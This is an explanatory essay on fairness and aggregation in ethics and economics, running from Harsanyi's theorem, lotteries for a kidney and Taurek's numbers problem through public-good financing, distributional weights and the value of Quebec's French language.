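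The theorem allows unequal weights. An official who multiplied Ana's years by 3 and Ben's by 1 would score Ana's survival at 30 and Ben's at 10, and would still satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions. A forum post, *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, compares this to an election in which everybody votes but some votes count for more. To get equal weights, we have to add anonymity, the condition that swapping people's names changes nothing. The dictum is therefore a further premise, since the theorem only shows that the weighted scores should be added up.

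Harsanyi thought he could do without a further ethical postulate, because he understood an impartial preference as the one a person would have if he were equally likely to be anybody in society. Such a person maximises the average of everyone's utilities. If he is equally likely to be Ana or Ben, he expects five years from any of the three options. But the equal odds take the place of the dictum here by giving Ana and Ben the same weight. If he had three chances in four of being Ana, he would want her to have the kidney.

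*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* takes up what the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection", that the utilities added together in the theorem may not represent well-being. If we multiply all of Ana's utilities by ten, they describe exactly the same preferences, so even equal weights mean nothing until somebody has put Ana's utilities and Ben's on a common scale. Years of life provide an obvious scale, provided a year is worth as much to one patient as to the other.

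### Diamond's coin

The economist Peter Diamond accepted Harsanyi's assumptions about individuals but rejected one about society. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond 1967), a short comment on Harsanyi's article, he considered two identical people and a good that only one of them could have. He thought it better to toss a coin than to give the good to one of them outright, because only the coin gives the other a "fair shake".

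| | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the kidney to Ana | Ana lives | Ana lives |
| Toss for it | Ana lives | Ben lives |

If the coin lands heads, the two policies have the same result. If it lands tails, one saves Ana and the other saves Ben, and these results are equally good. So the policies do equally well however the coin lands, and it seems to follow that they are equally good. This inference relies on the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that if two things are equally good, mixing each with the same third thing in the same proportions produces two equally good gambles. Here, mixing Ana's survival half-and-half with Ana's survival gives her survival for certain, and mixing Ben's survival half-and-half with Ana's gives the coin toss. Diamond denied that these are equally good, so he had to reject the axiom for society's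 preferences.

Fairness is a reason to treat society differently from a single person. When Ana chooses between gambles for herself, all the possible results are hers, so she can't be unfair to anyone else. The official's gamble decides which of two people will live, so it can be unfair to one of them.

Without independence, society's score need not be a plain sum. It could be the sum of the square roots of the patients' expected years. Giving the kidney to Ana would then score √10, or about 3.2, and tossing a coin would score √5 + √5, or about 4.5. This formula satisfies anonymity and the Pareto principle, and the coin scores higher because unequal chances lower the score.

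Harsanyi replied in the 1970s that people who act on behalf of others should, if anything, meet a higher standard of rationality than people who act for themselves. This is a reasonable objection to an official who is careless about risk, but a weaker one to Diamond, who had a reason for departing from the axiom. A utilitarian can also point out that tossing a coin stops doctors from favouring their friends and patients from offering bribes. Those benefits count, but they don't explain why the coin would be better in a hospital where everyone is honest.

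A more awkward problem arises after the toss. Suppose Ana wins. The doctors can now give her the kidney or toss again. If giving both patients equal chances was better than giving her the kidney before the toss, it seems to be better now too. On that reasoning, the doctors would keep tossing until the kidney was useless. The natural reply is that Ben has had his chance, but anyone who gives it accepts that Ana's getting the kidney after a fair toss is a different outcome from her getting it without one.

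Once we concede that, we can include the difference in the outcomes and keep Harsanyi's axioms. Suppose that having no chance is as bad for Ben as losing half a year of life. Giving the kidney straight to Ana then scores 9.5 and tossing the coin scores 10, so even a utilitarian prefers the coin. Broome and others have proposed redescribing outcomes this way.

The repair creates two problems. First, if we may include any feature we like in an outcome, no preference can violate the independence axiom. We therefore need an account of which features matter, and fairness is at least a plausible candidate. Second, Harsanyi's theorem requires society to rank every gamble over the outcomes, including one that is certain to end with "Ana gets the kidney by winning a fifty-fifty toss". That gamble is impossible, because she might lose a fifty-fifty toss.

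It's also unclear whether the unfairness makes Ben's life worse, since he may die without ever learning that there was a kidney. If the doctors have wronged him without lowering his welfare, we can include the wrong in the ranking only by giving up welfarism, the view that the ranking depends only on welfare.

### Fairness as a separate consideration

Broome's own theory of fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims to a good in proportion to the relative strength of those claims, as *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) summarises it. The theory does not depend on treating fairness as part of anyone's welfare. By a claim, Broome means a reason, owed to a person, for giving that person a good. If Ana were a surgeon whose recovery would save other people, that would be a reason to give her the kidney, but not one owed to her.

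When a good can be divided, people with equal claims get equal portions. Ana and Ben can't have half a kidney each, so Broome recommends a lottery as a partial substitute. It gives each patient an equal chance of having their claim satisfied, although only one of them will get the kidney.

Fairness in this sense is purely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's remark that it is "only a relative matter" and concludes that withholding the good from everybody would be fair. Throwing the kidney away would be perfectly fair to Ana and Ben, but it would waste ten years of life, and nobody thinks the doctors should do it. The reason for satisfying claims at all must therefore come from something other than fairness.

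This gives a plausible account of the original case. Discarding the kidney is the fairest option but yields the fewest expected years of life in total. Tossing a coin is less fair, because one patient gets the kidney and the other gets nothing, but it is fairer than choosing Ana by name and yields just as many expected years. The doctors should therefore toss a coin, and they can give this reason without claiming that doing so makes anyone better off.

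A sceptic may doubt that a chance is a share of anything. Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman, whose work Muñoz discusses, argue that when we owe people a good, a chance of getting it is not itself a good. If Ben loses the toss, he dies as soon as he would have if the doctors had never considered him. But the chance can still matter to him before the toss, when he has every reason to want it and could complain if the doctors refused it.

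### When one patient would gain more

Now suppose Ana would still gain 10 years but Ben would gain 9. Giving the kidney to Ana yields 10 years, and a fair coin yields an expected 9.5. A lottery weighted by the gains gives Ana 10 chances in 19 and Ben 9 in 19, and yields an expected (10 × 10 + 9 × 9) / 19, or about 9.53 years.

| Procedure | Expected years if Ben would gain 9 | Expected years if Ben would gain 1 |
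|---|---|---|
| Give the kidney to Ana | 10 | 10 |
| Weighted lottery | 9.53 | 9.18 |
| Fair coin | 9.5 | 5.5 |

The sum no longer produces a tie. Ana's one extra year decides who gets the kidney, and Ben has no chance of getting it, even though his nine years count in full. Like Spencer's ninety-nine patricians, he loses everything by a margin of one.

Tossing a coin loses an expected half a year of life per pair, so a health service that did this for a hundred such pairs would lose an expected fifty years, as much as five patients like Ana would gain from transplants. The weighted lottery reduces this loss only slightly when the two gains are close together, but much more when they are far apart. If Ben would gain only one year, a fair coin loses nearly half the expected benefit, while the weighted lottery gives him one chance in eleven and loses an expected 0.8 of a year. With Ana's gain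 fixed at ten years, the expected loss from the weighted lottery is never more than about 1.7 years, which happens when Ben would gain roughly four.

The square-root formula that favoured Diamond's coin leads to the same lottery. If p is Ana's chance, a lottery's score is √(10p) + √(9(1 − p)), which is highest when p is 10/19. So a society whose dislike of unequal chances matches this formula would choose Broome's proportions without appealing to claims. A society with a stronger or weaker dislike would choose different odds.

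But the strength of a claim may not depend on how many years a patient would gain. Both patients will soon die without the kidney, so if claims come from need, Ana's and Ben's may be equal, and the fair procedure is a fair coin toss. If claims come from expected benefit, the ratio is ten to nine. If waiting also strengthens a claim, somebody has to decide how many months on a waiting list are worth a year of extra life. Critics of Broome have objected that the right odds are almost impossible to calculate. A hospital could estimate them, but a rough estimate can hardly justify choosing a chance of 10/19 over 1/2.

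### One against five

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, borrowed a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Someone owns a supply of a life-saving drug, and six strangers will die without it. One of them, whom Taurek calls David, needs all of it. The other five need a fifth each. Most people think the owner should save the five. Taurek said he would toss a coin, giving each of the six an even chance of survival, and would do the same if there were fifty people on the other side. The coin saves an expected three people out of six, compared with five if the owner treats the larger group. With fifty against one, it saves an expected 25.5, compared with fifty.

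One of Taurek's arguments starts from a version in which David owns the drug. Taurek argued that David would do nothing wrong by keeping it, and that the five couldn't give him a reason to die for them. If they told him it would be worse for five people to die than one, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" And if David may put his own survival first, another owner may do so on his behalf.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David's permission is agent-relative, meaning that it lets him give priority to himself. Most people think a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, because the arm is his. It doesn't follow that he may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life when he would lose nothing by saving either. Taurek accepted that it does follow, special obligations aside. Few of his readers will agree, and they have good reason to reject the step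 from what David may do to what a third party may do.

Another of Taurek's arguments does not depend on who owns the drug. If the five die, none of them loses more than David would, and no one suffers all five losses. Similarly, he said, many minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine. He cared about each loss because of what it meant to the person who suffered it, so he saw no significance in the sum of the losses. He would count if he were rescuing valuable objects from a fire, but he refused to think of people that way.

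That is true, but Parfit denied that it is relevant. People who add up suffering claim only that fifty headaches might together be as bad as a migraine, not that they are one. One person can sensibly decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse for him than a single migraine, though he would never feel all fifty at once. If suffering can be summed without anyone feeling all of it at one moment, Parfit saw no reason why one person should have to feel all of it.

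He also explained why we might object to adding up harms in some cases but not in all. Many people would save one person from agony before saving any number from slight pain. Taurek presented his own view as a natural extension of that attitude, but people who hold it may only want to help whoever would be worst off. Parfit tested this by asking whether we should save one person with arthritis from blindness rather than save any number of blind people from arthritis. The single person faces the greater harm but would not end up worse off than the others. Anyone who hesitates here probably cares about the worst-off and does not object to adding in general. In the drug case everybody stands to lose the same thing, so that concern gives us no reason to favor David over any one of the five.

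Taurek claimed that flipping a coin would "best express" equal concern for everyone. Parfit claimed that equality favors saving the greater number, and ended his reply with the words "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Both appealed to the idea behind the dictum but reached opposite conclusions.

Muñoz argues that neither conclusion follows. Counting each for one requires anonymity, which both views satisfy. Taurek's view resembles unanimity rule, since any one person's interest, no matter whose, can block an obligation to save the others. Muñoz also notes that Taurek, contrary to a common misreading, said only that he *would* toss a coin if equal concern were his only motive, not that anyone must. On Taurek's view, the owner may save either group without tossing a coin. But he may not waste the drug by saving only one of the five when he could save all five without making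 anyone else worse off.

We need a further condition to get from anonymity to the view that numbers count. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed that each person's presence should make a difference. If one life is at stake on each side, the choice is evenly balanced, and a second person joining one side should tip it. Otherwise we would act as if she weren't there. Social choice theorists call this condition responsiveness. Muñoz finds it plausible but denies that equality requires it. Under a two-thirds majority rule, some ties survive a change of one vote, yet we don't usually think the rule treats voters unequally. Under unanimity rule, each voter can also turn a defeat into a tie by objecting, a power he lacks under majority rule.

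In another argument, Kamm tries to avoid adding people's losses together. Suppose we could save only Al, only Bob, or both Bob and Cait. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob, because it is better for Cait and worse for nobody. Saving only Bob is just as good as saving only Al, because the outcomes differ only in who is saved. We can therefore substitute Al for Bob in the first comparison, so saving Bob and Cait must be better than saving only Al.

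Muñoz thinks Taurek should deny that saving Bob and saving Al are equally good. Taurek can instead say that they are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are good in different ways and so not interchangeable. Improving the option of saving Bob then need not make it better than saving Al. Kamm and Parfit have made similar claims about different people's lives. But in the kidney case, if Ana's ten years and Ben's ten are only on a par, reducing Ben's gain to nine need not make Ana the better choice.

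In another argument, by Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman, a commander can send armour to an outpost with one soldier or to an outpost with five, and whoever goes without will die. If there were enough armour, he would have to give everyone some. Since there isn't, they argue, he should come as close as he can to an equal distribution, which means equipping the five. Muñoz points out that familiar measures of inequality don't support this. If we compare the soldiers pair by pair, there are five unequal pairs whichever outpost gets the armour, and none if nobody does. The three authors really have in mind a duty to spread rescue as widely as possible. That may be a good principle, but someone who cares only about total welfare can reject it and still count every soldier for one.

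Equal weights and addition also came from different premises in Harsanyi's theorem. None of this shows that Taurek is right. Muñoz himself finds Taurek's view close to incredible, and suspects only that no argument from premises both sides share will refute it.

Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, held that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between the five and the one, but that we should save the five without tossing it, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. On this view, whether to toss the coin depends on how much good we would expect to lose by doing so. The expected loss was zero when Ana and Ben had equal gains, and half a year when their gains were ten and nine years. Here it is two lives.

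Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, also thinks that both numbers and equal chances matter, and allows that we should perhaps toss a coin when the groups are close enough in size. This view needs a cut-off for how close is close enough. Jens Timmermann's "individualist lottery" avoids a cut-off by giving each of the six people one ticket, so that each counts for one. If David's ticket comes up, he gets the drug. If any of the others wins, that person needs only one-fifth of the drug, and the rest saves the other four. David therefore has a one in six chance of surviving, the others have five in six, and the expected number of survivors is about 4.3.

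### Lotteries and waiting lists

In *The moral importance of selecting people randomly*, Peterson recommended a lottery for pandemic influenza vaccine. Several national governments had adopted principles that considered factors such as a person's ability to contribute to society, and he thought these principles put too much emphasis on utility. Yet he based his case on consequentialism, the view that an action is right if and only if its outcome is the best available. In his argument, as in the redescription of Diamond's coin, the value of random selection lies in the outcome.

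Companies and hospitals have run such lotteries. In 2020 the drug company Novartis offered up to 100 free doses of Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy that cost about $2.1 million in the United States. Children under two were eligible if they lived in countries where regulators had not yet approved the drug, and the company chose among them by regular random draws. Some patient groups objected to choosing sick babies by lottery. That year the University of Pittsburgh's hospital system used a weighted lottery for remdesivir, an antiviral drug for Covid-19. It raised the chances of essential workers and people from deprived neighbourhoods, and lowered those of patients whom doctors expected to die within a year of another condition. These weights reflected several kinds of reason, and on Broome's definition an essential worker's usefulness to others would not strengthen her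 claim.

Kidney allocation relies mainly on scores and waiting lists. US rules that took effect in December 2014 graded kidneys from dead donors by how long they were likely to work. They also graded adult patients by how long they were likely to live after a transplant, using age, time on dialysis, diabetes and previous transplants. Patients in the top 20 per cent had priority for the top 20 per cent of kidneys. The rules took account of expected benefit only roughly, because they estimated how long a patient would live with a new kidney rather than how many years the kidney would add.

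Patients also earned one point for each year of waiting, so a single extra day could break a tie between Ana and Ben. If luck determines when someone's kidneys fail, a queue works somewhat like a lottery. But a queue that starts at registration favours people who reach a specialist early. The 2014 rules reduced this advantage by counting waiting time from the first day of dialysis, even for patients who joined the list later.

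The same rules gave as many as 202 extra points to patients whose immune systems would reject almost any donor's kidney. With equal points, these patients would have had a far smaller chance of a transplant than everyone else, because so few of the available kidneys would have suited them.

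## A lamp for a village

Everyone gets the whole of a street lamp, so nobody needs to draw lots for it, though some benefit more than others. Suppose three neighbours on an unlit lane are thinking of putting one up. Nora keeps the village inn and walks home after midnight, so the lamp is worth £70 to her, meaning she would pay up to £70 for it. It is worth £20 to Omar, who goes out some evenings, and £15 to Pia, who rarely does. The lamp costs £90. The neighbours have to decide whether to buy it and how to split the bill.

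### When a public good is worth its cost

Economists usually answer the first question with a condition from Paul Samuelson's 1954 article "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure". The condition is that the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost. A person's marginal benefit is what he would pay for a little more of the good, and the marginal cost is what a little more costs to produce. Samuelson later described the article as a mathematical exposition of a theory that went back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers.

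To see why, suppose the lamp burns oil and the neighbours can choose how long to leave it on. Another hour a night would cost 6p and be worth 4p to Nora, 2p to Omar and 1p to Pia. None of them would buy the hour alone, but if each pays slightly less than it is worth to them, they can cover the cost and all be better off. If the last hour were worth only 5p to the three of them together, they could all gain by giving it up and sharing the 6p saved. They run out of such improvements only when the three values add up to 6p.

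In symbols, let Bi(h) be the value of h hours to person i, and C(h) the cost. The neighbours' total gain is B1(h) + B2(h) + B3(h) − C(h). If each extra hour is worth less than the one before, the total is highest where

B1′(h) + B2′(h) + B3′(h) = C′(h)

where the dash marks the value or cost of a little more. The same equation covers private goods. Your bread is worth nothing to anyone else, so all the terms but yours are zero, and, as *Pure and Impure Public Goods* points out, the condition becomes the ordinary market one, on which your own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost.

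The neighbours cannot build part of the £90 lamp, so they need only compare its total value to them with its cost. It is worth £105 to them, £15 more than it costs, so they should build it.

That assumes they can raise £90 without further loss. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls Samuelson's condition the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, but only for taxes that don't distort people's choices. If the village taxed beer, and each pound raised cost the neighbours another 20p in lost trade and forgone drinks, the lamp would cost £108 in total and would not be worth building.

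### Splitting the bill

The obvious way to treat the neighbours equally is to charge them £30 each. Nora would gain £40, but Omar would lose £10 and Pia £15, so they would reject the lamp by two votes to one. The vote counts each person for one, but it doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses. A vote can also approve a lamp that is worth less than it costs. If a lamp were worth £31 to each of two neighbours and nothing to the third, the majority would vote to spend £90 on something worth £62.

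If they pay in proportion to what the lamp is worth to them, each pays six-sevenths of that value and all three gain.

| | Value of the lamp | Gain if each pays £30 | Proportional payment | Gain after proportional payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | £70 | £40 | £60.00 | £10.00 |
| Omar | £20 | −£10 | £17.14 | £2.86 |
| Pia | £15 | −£15 | £12.86 | £2.14 |

The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed a scheme of this kind in 1919. Each taxpayer pays a personal price for the public good. The prices must add up to its cost, and everyone must want the same amount at his own price. Suppose that once the oil lamp burns for five hours a night, a further hour would be worth 3.5p to Nora, 1.5p to Omar and 1p to Pia. If these are their prices per hour, all three want five hours, and together they pay the full 6p an hour.

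The £90 lamp has no last hour to price, so proportional payments are only the nearest equivalent. Other ways to split the cost also leave everyone better off. If Nora paid £66, Omar £13 and Pia £11, they would gain £4, £7 and £4. The total gain is £15 either way, so Samuelson's condition gives no reason to prefer one split to the other.

It is also not obvious that people should pay according to their benefit. If Pia's eyesight began to fail, she might value the lamp at £40 rather than £15, and her bill would rise although the lamp cost no more. It seems reasonable to charge Nora more because her business stays open late, but much less reasonable to charge Pia more because her eyesight is failing.

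### Why the neighbours might lie

To charge people according to their benefit, the village has to find out what the lamp is worth to them, and they have a reason to understate it. If Omar claims a value of £10, the reported total is £95, which still covers the cost, and his payment falls from £17.14 to £9.47. He would be free riding, which means enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it. But if Pia also understates her value by £10, the reported total falls to £85, which doesn't cover the cost, and the village goes without the lamp even though all three wanted it.

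Fixed payments don't solve the problem. If everyone must pay £30 whatever they report, Nora has a reason to claim the lamp is worth £700, and Omar and Pia have a reason to claim it is worth nothing.

In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke described a tax that makes it pointless to lie. Each person's default payment is £30, which is subtracted from the value they report. If everyone is honest, the net figures are +40 for Nora, −10 for Omar and −15 for Pia. They add up to +15, so the village builds the lamp.

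It then checks whether anyone's report changed the decision. Without Nora's figure the total would be −25 and there would be no lamp, so her report changed the decision. She pays an extra £25, which is what the decision costs the other two. Without Omar's figure the total would be +25, and without Pia's it would be +30. The village would build the lamp in either case, so neither pays the tax.

Nora pays £55 in all for something worth £70 to her. Exaggerating wouldn't change her bill, because the tax depends only on what Omar and Pia report. Claiming a value below £55 would lose her the lamp and her £15 gain. Omar could block the lamp by claiming it was worth less than £5 to him, but his report would then be decisive, so he would have to pay a tax equal to the £25 that Nora and Pia would together have gained, to avoid a loss of £10.

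The tax produces honest reports and the right decision about the lamp, but it has serious drawbacks. The village collects £115 for a lamp that costs £90, and it can't simply hand back the extra £25, because if Omar and Pia split the money, each would have a reason to exaggerate how much they disliked the plan. If Pia claimed that the lamp was worth only £6 to her, the village would still build it, but Nora's tax would rise to £34 and Pia's refund would rise from £12.50 to £17.

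Economists have proved that when people's values can be anything, no scheme can at once guarantee the efficient decision, make honesty everyone's best policy whatever the others do, and always collect exactly what the good costs.

The village could give the tax money to another village, but the three neighbours would then be worse off as a group than if they had never considered a lamp, because the lamp brings them a net gain of £15 and the tax takes £25. In a large town the loss per head is usually much smaller, because one person's report rarely changes the result.

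Omar and Pia still lose £10 and £15, as they would under plain equal payments. If the default payments were £60, £17.14 and £12.86, all three would gain and nobody would be decisive, so nobody would pay the tax. But the village can't set those defaults without knowing the values that the tax is supposed to reveal. If it bases the defaults on what people report, people have a reason to lie again.

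Two people can also cheat together. Suppose Omar and Pia both claim that the light would keep them awake and is worth minus £50 to them. The lamp then fails by so much that neither report alone changes the outcome, so they block it and pay nothing.

### Adding pounds and adding welfare

All these calculations add up what people would pay, which depends partly on what they can afford. Pia may offer only £15 because she has little money, even if the light would be very useful to her.

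Suppose Omar and Pia both earn the national median income and Nora earns four times as much, so that an extra pound adds only a quarter as much to her welfare as to theirs. Her £70 is then worth as much in welfare as £17.50 is to Omar. He gets more from the lamp than she does, although she would pay three and a half times as much for it. Adding up money values gives Nora's welfare four times the weight of Omar's or Pia's, much as the aristocrat counted every patrician pleasure double.

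Correcting for this can reverse the decision. With payments of £30 each, Nora's £40 gain counts as £10 and the others lose £25 between them, so the lamp lowers total welfare by the equivalent of £15. With proportional payments, her gain counts as £2.50 and theirs as £5, so the lamp raises total welfare by £7.50. The neighbours therefore can't decide whether to build the lamp before deciding who should pay, as they could when they counted only money values.

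Samuelson's condition can still serve as a test of efficiency. If the money values add up to more than the cost, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Under equal payments, Nora could give Omar £11 and Pia £16 and keep £13 of her gain. A policy passes Kaldor and Hicks's test if such compensation is possible, even if nobody pays it. But if Nora doesn't pay, Omar and Pia remain worse off, and the dictum may count against the lamp.

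One alternative is to give pounds different weights according to who gains or loses them. *The Green Book* (2026), which sets out how the UK government's officials should assess spending proposals, gives this formula for a group's weight:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

Officials first adjust incomes for the size and make-up of households. A pound for a group with half the median income then counts as about £2.46, and a pound for a group with Nora's income counts as about 16p. With these weights, the lamp would produce a net loss equivalent to £18.40 with equal payments and a net gain equivalent to £6.65 with proportional payments.

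The weights give a pound more value when it goes to a poorer person, so that equal gains in welfare count equally and each person still counts for one. The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate, based on a review of international evidence, of how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. If someone's income is 1 per cent higher, an extra pound is worth roughly 1.3 per cent less to him. Anyone who wants to favour the worse-off beyond this needs a different reason, like the one Sen gave for helping people who get less out of their income.

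The formula is still a rough way to apply the dictum. It uses the median income of a group, so it can't distinguish Omar from Pia, and it ignores every difference between people except income. Officials can choose whether to use it, but if they do, they must show the unweighted figures beside the weighted ones.

They also have to work out who ends up with the benefit. If Nora owned Omar's cottage and could charge him more rent because of the lamp, part of his gain would pass to her and should be given her weight. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers such pass-through from one market to another.

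The UK guidance also allows the wellbeing year, or WELLBY, a measure closer to Bentham's. One WELLBY is a one-point change in a person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. A point counts the same whether a landlord or a tenant gains it, so the measure needs no correction for income. It also treats a one-point rise as the same improvement for everybody, although a cheerful person and a gloomy one may use the scale differently.

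The US government adopted distributional weights in 2023 and withdrew them just over a year later. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4* (2023) allowed agencies to weight a regulation's net benefits by income, using an exponent of 1.4 instead of the UK's 1.3. An agency that used weights had to enter each transfer of money twice, as a cost to the payer and a benefit to the recipient. The two entries cancel in an unweighted sum, but with the UK weights, moving £10 from Nora to Omar would count as a gain of about £8.35.

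The executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (January 2025) instructed the director of the office to revoke the circular and reinstate the 2003 version. *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley, 2025) dates the withdrawal to February.

Economists had disagreed about the draft. In a peer review, *Advice on Guidance*, Blomquist (2025) wanted weighted estimates only to supplement unweighted ones, so that decision-makers could see efficiency and distribution separately. This is sensible, since a single weighted total can hide a disagreement about the exponent. But the unweighted total isn't neutral either, because it gives more weight to the welfare of the rich.

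### Aid to strangers as a public good

Nora, Omar and Pia wanted the lamp for their own use. People also care about things that will never benefit them, such as whether strangers in another country have enough to eat. When anyone relieves a famine, everyone who wanted it relieved gets what they wanted, whether or not they paid. So the relief is a public good for the people who care, as well as a private good for those who receive the food.

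Milton Friedman made this point in 1962, in a passage quoted in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*. He wrote that poverty distressed him and that he benefited equally from its relief whoever paid for it. People might all be willing to contribute "provided everyone else did", but not without that assurance. Harold Hochman and James Rodgers developed the idea in a 1969 article on redistribution that benefits givers as well as recipients.

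Christiano (2020) named such goods in *Moral public goods* and illustrated them with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants put together. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself. He therefore values keeping a coin a hundred times as much as giving it to a peasant, so he keeps it.

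If a tax takes one coin from every noble, the peasants receive a thousand coins, and each noble values that gain ten times as much as the coin he loses. Suppose the king taxes all incomes at one rate and divides the proceeds equally among everyone. If nobody works less as a result, each noble would most prefer a rate of about 45 per cent, and would slightly prefer even 90 per cent to no tax at all. Nobles who would never donate anything can therefore all vote for heavy redistribution.

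This argument needs only the Pareto principle, since everyone prefers the tax. It doesn't count each peasant for one. If each peasant did count for one, Bentham's argument from diminishing returns would favour redistribution until incomes were equal, well beyond the point at which the nobles would want to stop.

Counting donors' concern can even work against counting people equally. Suppose two famines are equally severe, but British taxpayers have heard of only one. If officials count what taxpayers would pay for relief as well as the welfare of the hungry, the victims of the better-known famine count for more. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting people's preferences about what happens to others because, he argued, someone's claim should not depend on how many people like him.

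The problem arises even when all the donors have the same amount of money. Suppose ten people have £1,000 each and all care about the same relief fund. For each of them, the value of spending another pound on himself is inversely proportional to what he already spends on himself. He would rather give that pound to the fund only if he already spends more than £5,000 on himself. Since each has only £1,000, nobody gives anything.

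If one of the ten owned the whole £10,000, he would keep £5,000 and give £5,000. If the ten make a binding agreement to contribute equally, each pound a person gives puts ten into the fund, so the amount he keeps before he prefers giving falls from £5,000 to £500. Each then gives £500, the fund still receives £5,000, and all ten prefer this to giving nothing. Equal budgets therefore produce no relief unless the ten make such an agreement, in which case they produce as much as the single owner would.

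Forethought finds the same pattern in a more general model. When people's spending on themselves has diminishing returns, spreading resources widely can reduce what they spend on shared goods unless they can coordinate. The results depend on people's preferences. Someone who always gives 3 per cent of his income to charity, however much good a pound does, won't give more even if others will match him. Forethought thinks many people behave roughly like this today.

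Economists have tested free riding in laboratory games that give players equal budgets. In a typical experiment, each of four players receives 20 tokens, and every token put into a common fund pays 0.4 of a token to each of the four. A selfish player contributes nothing. If all four do that, they finish with 20 tokens each, but if all four contribute everything, they finish with 32 each. Players usually contribute about half their tokens at first and less in later rounds. Many give more when they expect others to, which is roughly what Friedman described. But the players are in small groups and benefit from the fund themselves, so these experiments are weak evidence about millions of people giving to strangers.

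The evidence on real charity also fits the simple theory badly. If donors cared only about how much help the poor received, they would free ride heavily on one another, and each pound of public assistance would replace a pound of private giving. *Altruism, Free Riding, and Crowding Out of Private Charity* reports that neither prediction is even roughly consistent with the facts in the United States. People may give partly because they enjoy giving or feel obliged to do their share, and a tax that pays for relief doesn't replace those motives.

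Readers of *Moral public goods* raised other doubts in the comments. One pointed out that people differ in generosity, so if most voters support helping the poor, the most generous quarter might pay for it themselves. This is plausible for a soup kitchen, but less so for a national programme. Christiano's kingdom has a thousand nobles, so a noble would have to care a thousand times more to donate voluntarily than to support the tax, and the gap grows with the number of taxpayers. Another reader asked why governments have done so little to coordinate foreign aid if people see global poverty as a shared project. Christiano replied that governments rarely coordinate well on anything, so their failure here is weak evidence about how much people care.

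A voluntary agreement would be fairer to people who don't care about the poor than a tax would be, but it is hard to arrange. Each of the ten donors would like the other nine to sign while he keeps his £1,000. Forethought had hoped that better technology for making binding contracts would solve this, but concluded that free riding is surprisingly hard to escape.

Taxes escape it by making everyone pay. Christiano accepted that purely selfish people would lose from this, and thought the loss worth bearing. That loss is harder to accept when the losers care about a different public good. If nine-tenths of taxpayers want famine relief and the other tenth want to save a dying language, the majority can pay for the relief with everyone's money and leave nothing for the language.

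## A minority language

The speakers of a threatened language can sometimes win a vote. More than three-quarters of Quebecers speak mainly French at home, so they can pass laws to protect the language. But they make up only about 2 per cent of the population of Canada and the United States, and nearly everyone around them speaks English.

The main law is the Charter of the French Language, which Quebec's legislature passed in 1977 and strengthened in 2022. Children generally have to attend French schools unless a parent was taught mainly in English at a Canadian primary school. Since June 2025, firms with 25 or more employees (previously 50 or more) have had to take steps to make French their normal working language. On shop signs visible from outside, French generally has to take up at least twice as much space as other languages.

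The value of French may be only the sum of what it is worth to each speaker, even though no speaker would benefit without the others. Suppose each speaker gains one unit a year for every other person they can speak French with. Four speakers then gain three units each, or 12 in total. If a fifth person learns French, the total rises to 20, because the newcomer gains four units and the other four speakers gain one more each.

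This also gives a reason for the law. Suppose 100 families are choosing schools. An English school is worth three units to the family that chooses it, but each choice of English weakens French a little and leaves each of the other 99 families 0.05 units worse off. Every family does better by choosing English, whatever the others do. If they all choose it, each gains three units and loses 4.95. They would all be better off under a law that sent their children to French schools, much as the neighbours were better off when they all paid for the lamp.

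### Taylor's argument

The Montreal philosopher Charles Taylor thinks that calculations of this kind leave something out. He presented his essay "Irreducibly Social Goods" at a conference in 1986 and published it in 1990. Its target is welfarism, and in particular the assumption that "all goods are in the last analysis the goods of individuals", a phrase that Vuille (2013) quotes in *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social*. Taylor accepts the assumption for dams and national defence, which are good only because they benefit the people they protect. His argument that a culture is different has roughly these steps:

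1. Some valuable acts and experiences can exist only against a background of shared meanings.
2. That background belongs to a community's practices, and no individual has it alone.
3. If those acts and experiences are good, the culture that makes them possible is good too.
4. The culture is not just a means to them, because nothing else could have produced the same goods.
5. So the culture is good in itself, and its value is not a collection of benefits to individuals.

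The first two steps are convincing. In Vuille's example, a man can raise his hand and wave it alone on a desert island, but he can greet someone that way only where people treat the gesture as a greeting. Taylor's own example is that nobody among the Neolithic farmers of upper Syria could have called a woman sophisticated, because their language had no such category. Similarly, a Quebec comedian can get a laugh by using *tu* where politeness requires *vous*, but the joke doesn't work in modern English, which has only "you".

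The fourth step distinguishes a culture from a dam, because a wall might have kept the same village just as dry, but that joke could only have been made in French. Taylor concludes that cultures are worth fostering "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves", in a passage quoted in Rothfork's notes on *Philosophical Arguments*.

The problem is the inference from the fourth step to the fifth. Castling is a move in chess, so nobody can castle without the rules of chess, and the rules are not a replaceable means to castling. But if nobody had ever enjoyed chess, learned anything from it or admired a game, it is hard to see what would be good about the rules. A culture can likewise be irreplaceable even though its value comes from the lives of the people who share it.

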